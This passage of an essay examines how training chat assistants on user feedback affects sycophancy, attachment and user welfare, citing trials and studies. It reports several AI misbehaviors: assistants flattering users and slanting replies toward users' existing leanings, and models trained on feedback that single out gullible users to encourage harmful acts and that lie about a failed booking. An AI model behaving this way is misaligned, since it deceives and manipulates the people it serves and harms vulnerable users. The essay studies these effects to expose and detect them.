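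In a study with 200 people, assistants trained in the two ways received almost the same ratings at the end of the chat. The ratings diverged once buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit from the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
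| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants would have scored about the same on a standard approval test. The study is the best evidence that a remedy based on stated preferences can carry over to assistants, but shopping suits the method unusually well because buyers find out whether a television has 8K resolution. The training did much less to reduce flattery. The score on a general sycophancy test, where lower is better, fell from 0.685 to 0.667.

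Many conversations that get hearts have no outcome to check, and when there is one, people may misread it. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending messages that Claude wrote for them and said things like "it wasn't me." Asking users to rate the conversation later would catch those cases. But most users who had acted on a false belief that Claude had endorsed still held the belief, and would presumably rate the conversation just as highly a month later. Someone whom a chatbot talks out of apologizing also never learns how the apology would have gone.

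### Approval from people who disagree

Bridging requires several people to judge the same item, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's reply. Even a system built to collect ratings can run short of them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) identified a lack of ratings as a key bottleneck for notes that an AI revises in response to contributors' suggestions. The 19,146 versions received about 11 ratings or suggestions each, and a note effectively needs ten ratings to be eligible for display.

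A developer can get around the shortage by predicting the missing ratings. DeepMind trained a model to write statements that a group with differing opinions would approve of (Bakker and Chadwick, 2022, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*). A reward model predicted how each member would react, and a formula combined the predictions into a score for the group. More than 70% of the time, people preferred the trained model's statements to those of a model that had only been given instructions. They preferred them to the best opinions written by humans more than 65% of the time.

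In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar approach for Community Notes. A reward model would predict ratings from people with different viewpoints, and a language model would learn to write notes that the bridging algorithm scores highly. They warned that the language model could learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, or settle into a bland, inoffensive style.

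X has since used a related idea. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe an AI writer that uses a version of Grok trained on what raters have found helpful. In June 2026 this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. The researchers work for X. The figures don't show how much the training contributed, because the system also chooses promising posts, filters its drafts and deletes notes that are doing badly.

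How much bridging could help an ordinary assistant depends on whether people disagree about the flaw. Take the Polis formula, which multiplies two groups' approval rates, and three invented replies to a political question:

| Reply | Liberals who approve | Conservatives who approve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a liberal user | 90% | 20% | 0.18 |
| Sets out both sides | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
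| Dodges the question with warm good wishes | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Bridging, which rewards replies that both liberals and conservatives approve of, corrects political flattery but gives the highest score to noncommittal replies. It would not make an assistant more candid about personal conflicts, because people on both sides enjoy hearing that a quarrel was the other person's fault.

### Trials that last for weeks

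After the April 2025 update, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That plan assumes that people tire of a chatbot that tries too hard to please. Two long randomized trials of related assumptions had different results.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied warmth by adjusting the internal activity of an open model. They made it more or less "relationship-seeking," meaning inclined to joke, claim feelings and show a personal interest in the user. About 2,000 British adults each chatted with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

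In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than versions that avoided building a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. But people grew more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. They were sadder than other participants when conversations ended, and that difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet their emotional and social health was no better, and they did not find the replies more helpful.

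A month-long test of how much people liked the assistant would therefore have corrected much of the first impression. A holdout that measured retention might instead have favored the same versions, because people had become attached to them. The trial can't show whether this would have happened, because participants chatted on a fixed schedule rather than when they wanted to.

Ibrahim and colleagues studied sycophancy itself in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, and its appeal did not fade. From the start, people using the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than people using the neutral one, and the difference grew. They also became less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent just as much time with other people. Asking users later whether they like a chatbot may reveal that they tire of excessive warmth,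 but participants in this trial had not tired of flattery after three weeks.

Companies could measure such outcomes directly. The difference in social satisfaction was 0.20 standard deviations, which a survey with about 400 answers per group could detect. Real launch candidates would differ less than these deliberately extreme versions, so comparing them would take many more answers.

OpenAI has some experience with these measures from a randomized study with MIT, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which asked participants about loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Such studies need a control group. In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each chat with a companion, but loneliness also fell over the week among people who had no chatbot.

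### Publishing which signals enter training

Han and colleagues disclosed more about Meta's assistant than most companies do about a feed, including the signal, its weights and many of the side effects, though they redacted some figures. But outsiders would learn less from weights alone about a chatbot than about a feed. Someone who knows a feed's weights and predictions can work out how it would rank two posts, but nobody could have deduced from a weight of 0.3 that an assistant would start saying goodbye. The useful part of Meta's disclosure is the comparison between versions trained with and without the signal. Developers who already publish system cards could add a similar table for each kind of user feedback they train on.

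The EU's duty to disclose a recommender system's main parameters won't require this of ChatGPT, which the European Commission treats as a search engine.

### Where an assistant stops resembling a feed

A feed can promote only posts that somebody has written. When Facebook began rewarding comments in 2018, publishers took months to learn what worked, and some complained, including BuzzFeed, which warned Facebook that the incentives had gone wrong. An assistant writes its own replies, so it adapts as it is being optimized. Meta's training runs took one to two days, and there were no publishers involved who could give the company a similar warning.

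Outsiders also have less to examine, because a chatbot's replies are normally visible only to the user and the company, whereas anyone could read BuzzFeed's posts. Sharma and colleagues needed Anthropic's internal data for their study. Even they analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not follow how a person's reliance on Claude developed over weeks.

The most troubling difference is that an assistant can adapt what it writes to each user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a chatbot's first reply was 23.4 percentage points more likely to raise points in favor of an option if the user was already leaning toward it. The user doesn't see the reply that someone with the opposite leaning would have received.

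*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave a thumbs-up when a chatbot therapist encouraged them to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognize them from clues in the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

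Adding safety examples did little to stop the behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations did not reliably work either. In another scenario, a chatbot learned to lie about having booked a trip after the booking tool failed. With the filter, it stopped lying but nudged users to reconsider the trip instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected little or nothing, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from before training.

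These were small models, and other language models played the users. The results with real people have been milder. Neither the April 2025 update to GPT-4o nor Meta's training on hearts showed a model singling out vulnerable users. Giving a model more information about a person also may not always make it more appealing. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

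An average over all users could easily miss targeting, though. If a chatbot gave harmful encouragement to the susceptible 2% in half of their conversations, and all users chatted equally often, only 1% of conversations would be affected. Developers can test for targeting directly by asking a model the same question many times and changing only the description of the user. Williams and colleagues did this with two almost identical users, one of them described as gullible, and the model gave them opposite advice.
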